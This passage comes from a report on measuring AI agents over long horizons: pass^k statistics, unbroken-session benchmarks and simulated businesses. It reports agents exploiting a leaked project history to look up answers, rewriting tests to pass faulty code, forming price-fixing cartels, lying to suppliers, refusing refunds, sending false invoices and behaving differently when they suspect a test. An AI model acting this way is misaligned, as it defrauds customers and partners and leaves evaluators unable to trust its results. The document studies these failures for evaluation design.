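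This only gave an answer at the end, so they added a way to measure learning along the way. Each day they picked a new random group from users who normally saw the old ads, and showed them the new ads for that day:

learned effect = click rate of users with a long history of the new ads − click rate of users who have them only today

Both groups see the same ads today and differ only in their past, much as the paired coding test runs one task from two histories. Users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially.

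Each study took about three months, so Google also wanted an early measure to predict the later effect. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that ad relevance and landing-page quality drove users' later willingness to click. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to account for each ad's long-term impact. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reported that this benefited both users and the business.

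The prediction worked for many changes to the choice and number of ads, but changes to page design were much harder to model. The small number of completed studies also made overfitting a serious risk. Several studies tested similar changes, so a model fitted to some of them could look more accurate than it was when tested on the others.

### Choosing when to measure

| Measure | Cost | Typical failure |
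|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Low, and possible for every conversation | Favours pleasing or misleading replies and misses effects that build up |
| Delayed outcome | Weeks or months of follow-up with many people, some of whom drop out | Arrives too late for a decision, or misses a small effect in the noise |
| Early measure that predicts a late outcome | Many long studies at first, then little | Stops predicting when the product changes in a new way or training targets the measure |

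The cost of a delayed outcome depends heavily on the size of the effect. If d is the difference between two equal groups in standard deviations, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about

people per group = 15.7 / d²

Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference in social satisfaction of 0.20 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size requires about 390 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300. Even the smaller effect could matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

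To validate an early measure, a developer needs past experiments with results for both that measure and the late outcome. The early measure is useful if an experiment's effect on it predicts the experiment's effect on the late outcome, including for kinds of change that the developer left out when fitting the model. A correlation between the two among users isn't enough, as the trial with voluntary chatbot use shows.

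Conversation length is an early measure that is easy to collect. In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), messages expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience also predicted longer conversations, so a developer who rewarded length could encourage both kinds of message.

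Training can also ruin a measure that used to work. In Liang and colleagues' human study, immediate ratings correlated with true benefit for the hindsight-trained model, but not significantly for the model trained on immediate feedback. This is a reason to keep at least one late outcome out of training and use it only for evaluation. Training on late outcomes is also risky, because a model could improve them by changing what its users want (a later section covers systems that influence their own future inputs).

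For a chat model, immediate ratings are still an easy way to find obvious faults, and simulated hindsight can help when the result of the advice can be checked. To measure effects that build up over time, a developer could borrow Google's design by randomly giving users the old or new model for several weeks, then switching everyone to the same model and comparing the groups. The developer should clear the chatbot's memory at the switch, because otherwise a difference could come from what the software has stored about the users rather than a change in the users.

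## Testing agents over many tries and unbroken sequences of tasks

Most benchmarks give an agent one try at each task, reset everything between tasks, and report the share of tasks it completes. That average works when the cumulative outcome is the sum of the episodes' results, but not when the outcome depends on every episode succeeding, or on at least one succeeding. If episodes affect each other, the test also has to run them without resets.

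### Average success, pass@k and pass^k

An agent's average success on a task, also called pass@1, is its chance p of completing the task on a single try. By the earlier formulas, the chance that all k independent tries succeed (pass^k) is pᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.8 and five tries, the chance that all succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.97%.

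A benchmark score averages over tasks, though, and some tasks are much easier for an agent than others. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent with a 20% chance of success on three quarters of tasks and an 80% chance on the rest. Its average success is 35%. Putting 35% into the formulas gives a pass^5 of 0.5% and a pass@5 of 88%. Applying the formulas to each kind of task and then averaging over all tasks gives the correct figures, 8% and 75%. The first calculation is wrong because tries at the same task share its difficulty, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

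An agent with 80% average success can therefore have a pass^5 anywhere between 33% and 80%. It is 33% if all tasks are equally hard, and 80% if the agent always succeeds at four fifths of them and always fails at the rest. In either case, a user who brings five different tasks, picked at random from the same mix, has a 33% chance that all five succeed.

Pass^k can be much higher than the average success rate raised to the power k. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 20 tries at each of 507 office and customer-service tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim, and checked the resulting records. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of tries and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, which is also its chance of completing 20 different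 tasks, picked at random, without a failure. Pass^k is therefore the right measure for a job that recurs in nearly the same form, like a payroll run, while the average raised to the power k is closer for a help desk whose customers all want different things.

Averages can also hide large differences between agents. Kimi-K3's average was 57.4%, 9 points below Claude Opus 5's, but its pass^20 was 17.6%, 30 points below Claude Opus 5's.

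A high pass@k overstates an agent's usefulness unless something can recognise the successful try and the failed ones do no harm. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, but only 11% every time. Every try in the benchmark started from fresh records, whereas in a real shop a refund to the wrong customer would remain after a successful retry. When Li and colleagues trained this model with reinforcement learning, its average rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, but Milletarì and Kundu found almost no change in pass@20. The training seems to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do, without adding many new ones.

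To estimate these quantities from c successes in n tries at a task, evaluators use

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. Eight successes in ten tries give an estimated pass^5 of 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, which is too high on average because this shortcut can count the same successful run several times. The evaluator should calculate the estimate for each task and then average over tasks. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, both formulas assume that earlier tries leave nothing behind that could affect later ones.

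### How errors compound along a chain

A long task is a chain of steps, so the same arithmetic applies inside it. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent never recovers from an error, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest chain an agent can complete with probability s:

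number of steps ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693, so an improvement that barely shows on a test of single steps lets the agent attempt ten times as many steps with the same odds of finishing them all.

Real errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. To find out why, they rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduces it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted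 more wrong answers. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it. The models date from 2025 and the task is artificial, so the effect may be smaller in current agents.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a human. It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that such data can't separate a falling failure rate within each task from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Over all tasks, the failure rate at the first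 step is 5.5%. Among runs that survive 20 steps, the failure rate at the next step is 2.2%, even though the rate never changed within any task, because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed.

*The Horizon Gap* treats independent compounding as a useful null model and adds that long runs tend to end either well or badly derailed. This is a good reason to test an agent on runs as long as the user needs, because extrapolating from short tasks could overestimate or underestimate its success.

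### Forty tasks in one session

Deployed coding assistants and personal agents often keep the same session going from one task to the next. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects performance by running each task from two existing benchmarks both in a fresh session and as part of a long sequence in one session, with the tasks and graders unchanged. The *sequential gap* is the success rate in the long sequence minus the rate in fresh sessions.

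GAIA2 simulates a smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. Froger and colleagues arranged 255 of its tasks into 20 sequences of 4 to 20 tasks, in which the conversation, files and state of the apps all persisted. Completing a task correctly never made a later one impossible, but the agent's mistakes remained in place for the tasks that followed. The researchers also used 420 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real issues from software projects, in 11 sequences, most 40 tasks long. Before each task they restored the project to the right starting version, so only the conversation and the agent's home folder carried over. Pan and colleagues did the reverse in the experiment described earlier, keeping the code but not the agent's memory.

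Each agent went through the GAIA2 sequences five times and the SWE-Bench Pro sequences three times. The table gives the sequential gaps in percentage points, with k = 5 for GAIA2 and k = 3 for SWE-Bench Pro:

| Model | Measure | GAIA2 Search | GAIA2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average success | −1.4 | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| | Pass^k | −1.2 | −6.3 | −4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Average success | +1.9 | −2.7 | −0.2 |
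| | Pass^k | +5.0 | −13.7 | −7.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Average success | −5.3 | −6.3 | −6.1 |
| | Pass^k | −16.3 | −8.4 | −10.7 |

Average scores over the three settings stayed about the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but fell 5.9 points for DeepSeek v4 Pro, though its drop on GAIA2 Execution alone could be due to chance. All three had scored between 50% and 54% on SWE-Bench Pro in separate sessions, so an ordinary test would not have revealed this difference.

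Pass^k fell in eight of the nine comparisons. On GAIA2 Execution, GPT-5.4 completed 85 of the 95 tasks at least once under both arrangements, but the number it completed all five times fell from 45 to 32. This is probably because each run of a sequence builds up its own history, and a bad start affects later tasks that would otherwise have gone well.

The table's figures for GPT-5.4 in the unbroken sessions on SWE-Bench Pro are inconsistent. It reports that the model solved 60.2% of tasks at least once and 36.9% all three times, which would make its average at most 52.4%, but the reported average is 53.6%. At least one of the three figures must be wrong or leave out some runs. The overall pattern doesn't depend on this cell. The pass^k figures also have no confidence intervals.

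Pass^k here measures how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task across separate runs of the sequence. For a user who needs every task in one session to succeed, the relevant measure is instead the share of sessions without a failure.

### What changed in the agents' behaviour

All three models wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text) per task in the unbroken sessions. On GAIA2 the drop began with the second task, long before the conversation approached the model's length limit. Froger and colleagues compared each task with a separate run of the same task, so easier later tasks don't explain the drop. Writing fewer tokens may not lower the cost much, because the model has to reread a longer history at every turn.

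Some of the saving on GAIA2 came from agents writing small Python scripts to search contacts or filter messages, then reusing them from the home folder in later tasks. In one sequence, a script fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, so every later task that used it could miss anyone further down the list. Over 1,574 runs, scripts with a fixed limit like this one succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked they had retrieved every record. The comparison doesn't adjust for the model or the task, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

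On SWE-Bench Pro, agents looked at 24% to 32% fewer files and made their first edit sooner. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 this was mostly efficient, since they already knew the project from earlier tasks and their average success hardly changed. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its output by 60% and made broad edits early. It also changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 in separate sessions, and a test rewritten to fit a faulty change can no longer catch the fault.

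A smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, suffered most. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 45.8% to 25.6%. It spent an average of 1.1 turns per task on testing, down from 3.8, and later in the sequences it increasingly submitted no change at all, which accounts for roughly 30% of the loss. (A later section describes how training in unbroken sessions reduced this gap.)

### Why a larger context window made results worse

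Every model did worse when Froger and colleagues enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the main experiment the window held 200,000 tokens, and when a SWE-Bench Pro session came close to that limit, software replaced the older part with a summary. Raising the limit to a million tokens let sessions keep up to 900,000 tokens of history, but the sequential gap grew to −4.3 points for GPT-5.4, −7.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. If detail lost in the summaries had caused the gap, the larger window should have narrowed it.

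Models often use information less well when it is buried in a very long text. With the larger window, the agents also cut their effort further, especially towards the end of a sequence. The summaries in the smaller window had partly reversed the drop in effort. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote 29% as much just before a summary as it did in separate sessions, and 46% as much just after one, though its success rate didn't measurably improve.

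Shrinking the context window to 32,000 tokens on GAIA2 led to frequent summaries, which lowered success by 2 to 12 points even in separate sessions. Two of the three models also wrote more when the tasks ran in sequence than in separate sessions, because they had to work things out again. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 did 5.6 points better on the Search tasks in an unbroken session than in separate ones. Its saved scripts may have made up for the smaller window, but the experiment can't confirm this. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effects of long histories, lost detail, outdated beliefs and reduced effort.

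### Tests that reward learning from earlier tasks

Froger and colleagues used tasks that an agent can complete without having seen any of the others, so an agent that is good at learning from experience has little chance to show it. Other benchmarks deliberately use related tasks. In *Continual Learning Bench*, for example, Asawa and colleagues (2026) built series of tasks that share a hidden pattern, such as an opponent's strategy or the way a disease spreads. They measured how much an agent gains from experience separately from its initial ability. Agents often read too much into their latest observations, and keeping the earlier tasks in the conversation worked better than dedicated memory systems.

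*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng et al., 2026) applies the idea to machine-learning research. Five agents worked through series of three to five related problems, usually with 30 minutes for each, once in a persistent session and once with a reset before every problem. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the best solution so far was on average 24 points better (on a 100-point scale) in the persistent sessions. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had clearly better final results with persistence, by 7.6 points. Persistent sessions mostly helped agents produce a first working solution sooner, so they are much more useful to someone in a hurry than to someone who only cares about the final model. Most of these comparisons are based on a single pair of runs each.

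Qin and colleagues also replaced the persistent session with written notes on earlier experiments. Relevant notes didn't reliably lead to better final results than notes from an unrelated series, and sometimes they kept an agent on a weak approach.

*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 161 service tasks in which a customer returns after earlier sessions and some facts may have changed. Gemma4-31B did best, completing 78% of tasks at least once in three tries and 48% all three times. The agents often assumed that what they knew about the customer was still true, and skipped calls to check details such as whether a membership was still active. Some of these failures may have been harmless, because an agent that skips an expected call fails the task even if the final records are correct.

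Memory software doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 memory methods and found none that worked well everywhere. Adding one of them, Mem0, to DeepSeek-V3.2 raised its accuracy from 32% to 52% on a test of recalling facts from long conversations, but lowered it from 65% to 49% on simple questions where newer facts had replaced older ones.

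These designs answer different questions:

| Design | Can show | Can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate tries at each task | How reliably the agent completes each task | Any effect of earlier tasks |
| Ordinary tasks in one session, each paired with a separate run | Whether carrying on without a reset helps or hurts in normal work | Which part of the history is responsible, or how well the agent learns when there is more to learn |
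| Related tasks, with and without a reset | Whether the agent can learn from one task to the next | How often real work offers such lessons |
| New tasks after a prepared history, as in *MOMENTO* | Whether the agent finds old information and checks it | The effect of the agent's own earlier mistakes |

### How many runs, and how many tasks

A single run per task is often too noisy to compare two agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times each on 500 coding tasks. The same agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and turning off random sampling of the model's words didn't remove the variation. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the difference between two agents has a margin of error of about 4 points after one run each and 1.3 points after ten, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points from single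 runs could easily be luck.

Extra runs only reduce the noise on the tasks already in the test. If the developer wants to know how the agent will do on other tasks of the same kind, the choice of tasks also matters. For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give

variance of the average = (V + W/N) / M

Here V is the variance of the tasks' true success rates p, and W is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. With 500 attempts in total, the standard error is 3.4 points for 100 tasks run five times each, but 2.2 points for 500 tasks run once each. Adding new tasks is therefore better than repeating old ones for estimating an average, as long as new tasks are available and representative. Estimating pass^k, however, requires at least k runs of every task.

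Treating repeated runs of one task as separate tasks makes the result look far too certain. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 2.5 points that way, but the correct figure was 7.3.

A perfect record can also overstate an agent's reliability. An agent that succeeds in all 20 tries at a task could still have a true success rate of only 86%, since an agent with that rate would succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least 99%, a developer needs 299 tries without a failure.

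### Whole sequences and the order of tasks

In an unbroken session, one bad script can spoil ten tasks, so the results within a sequence are not independent. Froger and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole sequences:

1. Draw as many sequences as the test contains, at random and with replacement, keeping all the tasks and repeated runs of each sequence together.
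2. Calculate the sequential gap for this sample, using the matching separate runs.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

By this reckoning, the SWE-Bench Pro test has 11 units rather than 420. Even a correlation of 0.05 between results within a 40-task sequence makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent tasks. With only 11 sequences, the interval is also rough and may be too narrow. A developer should usually add new sequences before repeating existing ones.

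The order of tasks also needs planning. Only 95 of the 160 GAIA2 Execution tasks could share a sequence, because the others conflicted, for instance by changing something that a later task relied on. Froger and colleagues used one fixed order, so their results don't show how much the order matters. If real work arrives in a natural order, as with the history of a software project, the test should keep it. Otherwise the developer can test every agent on the same set of random orders that avoid conflicts, so that each task sometimes comes early and sometimes late. The developer can also run each task on its own, to avoid mistaking hard tasks late in a sequence for a decline in the agent's performance.

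### Loopholes that resets hide

An agent in an unbroken session can also learn how to cheat. In a pilot run of *No Reset*, a faulty setup let agents find the later history of each software project, including the developers' own fixes. Agents discovered during the early tasks that they could look up the answers, and by the third task they succeeded 100% of the time. Froger and colleagues discarded the run and removed the later history. The exploit never appeared in separate sessions, because each reset erased what the agent had found.

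A sudden rise in success partway through a sequence could mean that the agent has learned something useful or that it has found a loophole in the test. The scores look the same in both cases, so the developer has to read the transcripts around the point where the rise began. A pilot run without resets is worth doing even if the benchmark will later use them, because a more capable agent may need only one task to find a loophole that took another agent three.

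## Scoring a long run by its final result

Most of the tests so far score single tasks and then combine the scores. A developer can instead give an agent one long job and score only the final result. Simulated businesses suit this design because money, stock and reputation carry over from day to day. A current model can easily order stock, set a price or answer a complaint, but a mistake it makes in March can still be costing the business money in October.

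### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) set the pattern for many later tests. In it, an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location of its vending machine. The agent searches online for wholesalers, orders by email, has goods moved from storage to the machine, and sets prices. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a program calculates each day's sales from prices, the day of the week, the season and the weather.

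Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. A person who tried the task once, for five hours and without preparation, reached $844.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the job to a full simulated year and makes it harder. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or use bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries can arrive late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent is scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year, as its instructions state, and the score is normally averaged over five runs.

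This selection of scores combines the leaderboard with newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
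| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Scores have risen quickly. Inc. reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about $8,017 in February 2026, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly doubled the Opus score. A straight line through the successive records rises by $822 a month. Scores could still go much higher. According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, though this figure doesn't come from a person actually playing.

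General ability doesn't guarantee a high score. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most advanced models of late 2026, came 12th. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, it recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible set-up and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. It's unclear whether the suspicion caused the timid trading, but a model that believes it is being tested may behave differently than it would in a real shop.

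### An online shop and a startup

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 365 days of an online shop, using records of 98,843 real products. The agent starts with 3,000 yuan, a third of it held as a deposit. It can list up to 50 products and can act every 12 hours. Each sale triggers a purchase from a supplier, which uses cash immediately. The customer's payment arrives later, as do any refunds, fines and bad reviews.

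Eight models ran the shop three times in each of two agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools), for 48 runs across 16 configurations. The best configuration, Qwen3.7-Max in the Hermes framework, finished with an average of 59,460 yuan, 27.3% of the 217,610 yuan averaged by three people who had never run an online shop. A simple program that replaced inactive products and followed the daily market report made 24,480 yuan, more than 6 of the 16 configurations did.

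A per-order score would have produced a very different ranking. The people had a lower profit margin than 14 of the 16 configurations and paid more in fines than any of them. Their profit was about 23 yuan per order, compared with 29 for the best configuration. They finished far ahead because they filled 9,442 orders to its 1,929.

In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs a startup for a year with $200,000 and eight employees. It chooses contracts, assigns staff and pays monthly salaries that rise with every completed task. Repeated success with one client cuts the work on that client's later tasks by up to half. With about a third of clients, the work at least triples once the agent accepts a task, and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent can see only its last 20 turns, so it has to use a notepad to keep information for longer.

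He et al. ran 12 models with three random seeds each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 with more than $1 million. Seven models finished below their starting capital on average, and 14 of the 36 runs went bankrupt. The models' results diverged after only about 60 days. The best models concentrated early on one or two clients, so each success made the next one easier. Models that spread their work gained little of this advantage, and salaries gradually overtook their income.

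### How long runs go wrong

Failures in the original vending test often began when the agent misread a delivery date. A supplier's email gave the day an order would arrive, and the agent assumed that morning that the goods were already in storage. When restocking failed, the agent only needed to check again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini wrote about 1,300 messages describing tool calls in words without making any.

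In *MerchantBench* the errors are less obvious and last longer. In one run Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly decided that removing weak listings would send more customers to the remaining ones. Demand for each product was independent, but the agent kept removing listings and went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end date in one run and stopped filling empty listings with 83 days to go. Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 of another run that its shop couldn't recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision windows.

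Many agents also acted less as the year went on. Configurations that used their tools more tended to finish with more money, though this doesn't show that more activity would have helped the others. GPT-5.6 Sol in the simpler framework was active in almost every window but made less than a fifth of the human average.

Agents sometimes noticed a problem but didn't act on it. In *YC-Bench*, Grok 4.20 noted that it had about a month of money left, then accepted a task from a client whose tasks had always failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking deadlines and a rule to take one task at a time, but on the next turn it accepted four tasks without inspecting any. *YC-Bench* describes this as a gap between reasoning and execution, but its instructions told agents to run multiple tasks at once when possible, so Sonnet may have been following them instead of its own better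 rule.

Running out of memory explains little of this. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.17 across nine models) between when an agent's memory filled up and when it stopped selling. GPT-4o mini did worse when they gave it more memory. In *YC-Bench*, He and colleagues tested four models with longer histories, and all four did worse once the window grew past 20 or 30 turns. These results are consistent with the experiment on larger context windows in the previous section, although none of these tests identifies the cause.

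Because early mistakes carry over, runs of the same agent can end very differently. The standard deviation of Qwen3.7-Max's winning configuration was 55% of its mean. With three runs, that gives a standard error of about 19,000 yuan, which is larger than its 6,500-yuan lead over the second-best configuration. GPT-5.6 Sol in the simpler framework varied by only 3%, so an owner who had only one attempt might prefer it.

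### What agents did for a higher balance

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines at one location. The agents can email and trade with each other, but each is scored on its own final balance. Customers nearly always buy the cheapest option, so the agents undercut each other. They can all finish with more money if they agree to stop.

Claude models have often agreed to fix prices. In the games described in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wondered whether anyone would report it for collusion, then accepted a deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five later games in which Claude Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but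 it later considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is only moderate evidence that the models differ. Claude Opus 5 later proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

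However, Opus 5.5 did lie to suppliers. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. In another, it claimed that its supplier was charging a discounted price which that supplier had refused to give, and the new supplier matched it. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up, so it doesn't count honest memory errors. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, kept goods it had never paid for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments.

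Customers also lost money. Opus 4.6 promised one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it, and Grok 4.7 refused most refund requests.

The score accurately measures the stated outcome, which is the balance at the end of the year. A false quote that saves $50 does raise that balance by $50. But the stated outcome is too narrow, because it leaves out things most owners care about, such as staying within the law and treating customers fairly.

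The evidence doesn't establish that scoring by final balance causes the misconduct. Andon Labs tells agents that they should maximise their balance and that nothing else counts, and it hasn't reported how the same models behave under gentler instructions. Models also behave very differently under the same rule. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest score, never lied, according to Andon Labs. Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessor and made much less money, but this is weak evidence that honesty reduces earnings, because much of its loss came from falling for scams and leaving its machine half empty.

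Some of the agents knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. This might make the results a poor guide to real businesses, but agents have also behaved badly with real money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for work it hadn't done, which made up most or all of the $12,431 that the agents billed, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. (Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices.)

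A developer who uses final balance should therefore count violations separately and set a limit on them in advance. Subtracting a fine from the balance is simpler, but a large enough profit can then offset the fines for any number of lies.

The balance also excludes the model's API fees, though these are much easier to account for. A simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

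### What counts on the last day

Scoring a run by its final result requires valuing whatever is left when the run stops. The original *Vending-Bench* counted unsold goods at their purchase price. In its most successful run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products while older stock sat in storage, and all of the unsold stock counted toward the score. Vending-Bench 2 counts only money in the bank. This prevents hoarding from raising the score, but it also means that a supplier's trust or a customer's goodwill is worth nothing on the last day. An agent that knows the run is about to end has a reason to refuse refunds, just as an agent in the button example has a reason to press the button in its final episode.

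*MerchantBench* handles this better. When the year ends, the agent stops acting but its open orders continue until customers have paid or received refunds, and the score is

final net assets = cash + deposit + funds in transit + money owed by customers

Losses on late orders therefore still count, although the shop's reputation does not.

Another option is to end the run at random. If it stops with probability h after each day, a profit on day t counts only if the run gets that far, which happens with probability

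(1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹

Maximising expected total profit is then the same as maximising a discounted return with γ = 1 − h, and the agent has no known last day to exploit. The results will be noisier, though, because some runs will be much longer than others.

Stopping a run too early can reward an agent for doing very little. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, while Claude Fable 5.2 lost an average of $203 but made 11 sales. Three days is hardly long enough to earn back money spent on advertising, so the ranking mostly reflects which model spent least, as with the penny bets in KellyBench, and can't show which businesses would have been worth keeping.

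### Noise, cost and finding the mistake

A year-end balance is closer to what an owner wants than a pass rate on separate tasks. An agent also can't raise the balance by finishing one task in a way that spoils the next, unless the damage comes after the end date. But each run is expensive and produces only one number.

On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, the average balances have margins of $373 to $2,094. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are only $245 apart, so their order means little. If the margins are standard deviations between runs, and a typical one is $1,200, the earlier formula for comparing two groups gives about 23 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting a $1,000 difference. At the Opus 5.5 price of $476 per run, that costs about $11,000 per model. If the margins are instead standard errors of a five-run average, the comparison requires about five times as many runs.

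The final number also makes it hard to find the agent's mistake. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, criticizes terminal outcomes in general for this. When Opus 4.8 scored badly, Andon Labs had to look at what it did during the year to find out why. The model had sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and had accepted prices about twice as high.

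The underlying cause remained unclear. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning effort from the highest setting, while Fable 5 performed about the same at every setting. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled Opus 4.8's context window and forced the software to summarise the history more often, so the model forgot more. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the amount of reasoning and the number of summaries together, so their effects can't be separated.

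Some newer benchmarks report additional scores next to the final one. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which an agent runs up to four online stores for a year, separately measures negotiation, fraud avoidance, cash flow, efficiency, execution and learning. These scores help identify an agent's weaknesses, but they can't show how much each one reduced the final score. For example, an agent might negotiate badly all year but lose most of its money in one fraud.

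Because the business is simulated, a developer can test how much a doubtful decision cost. The developer saves the state just before the decision, changes only that decision, and lets the agent continue from both versions several times with the same later demand and supplier problems. The average difference in final balance estimates what the decision cost. This applies the paired test for coding agents to a single decision. Each pair requires two more runs to the end of the year, so it makes sense to read the transcripts first and test only the few decisions that look most expensive.

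## Training agents across episodes

Per-episode training pushes an agent towards a cumulative outcome only if each episode's reward includes that episode's effect on the outcome. The easiest fix is to change only the reward. If nobody can write down such a reward, the developer can join several episodes in training, so that later results count towards the reward for earlier decisions. This is harder, and the results so far are mixed.

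### Rewards that add up to the outcome

Let F be a measure of progress towards the cumulative outcome, calculated from the state of things between episodes. The reward for an episode is the change in F:

r = F(after) − F(before)

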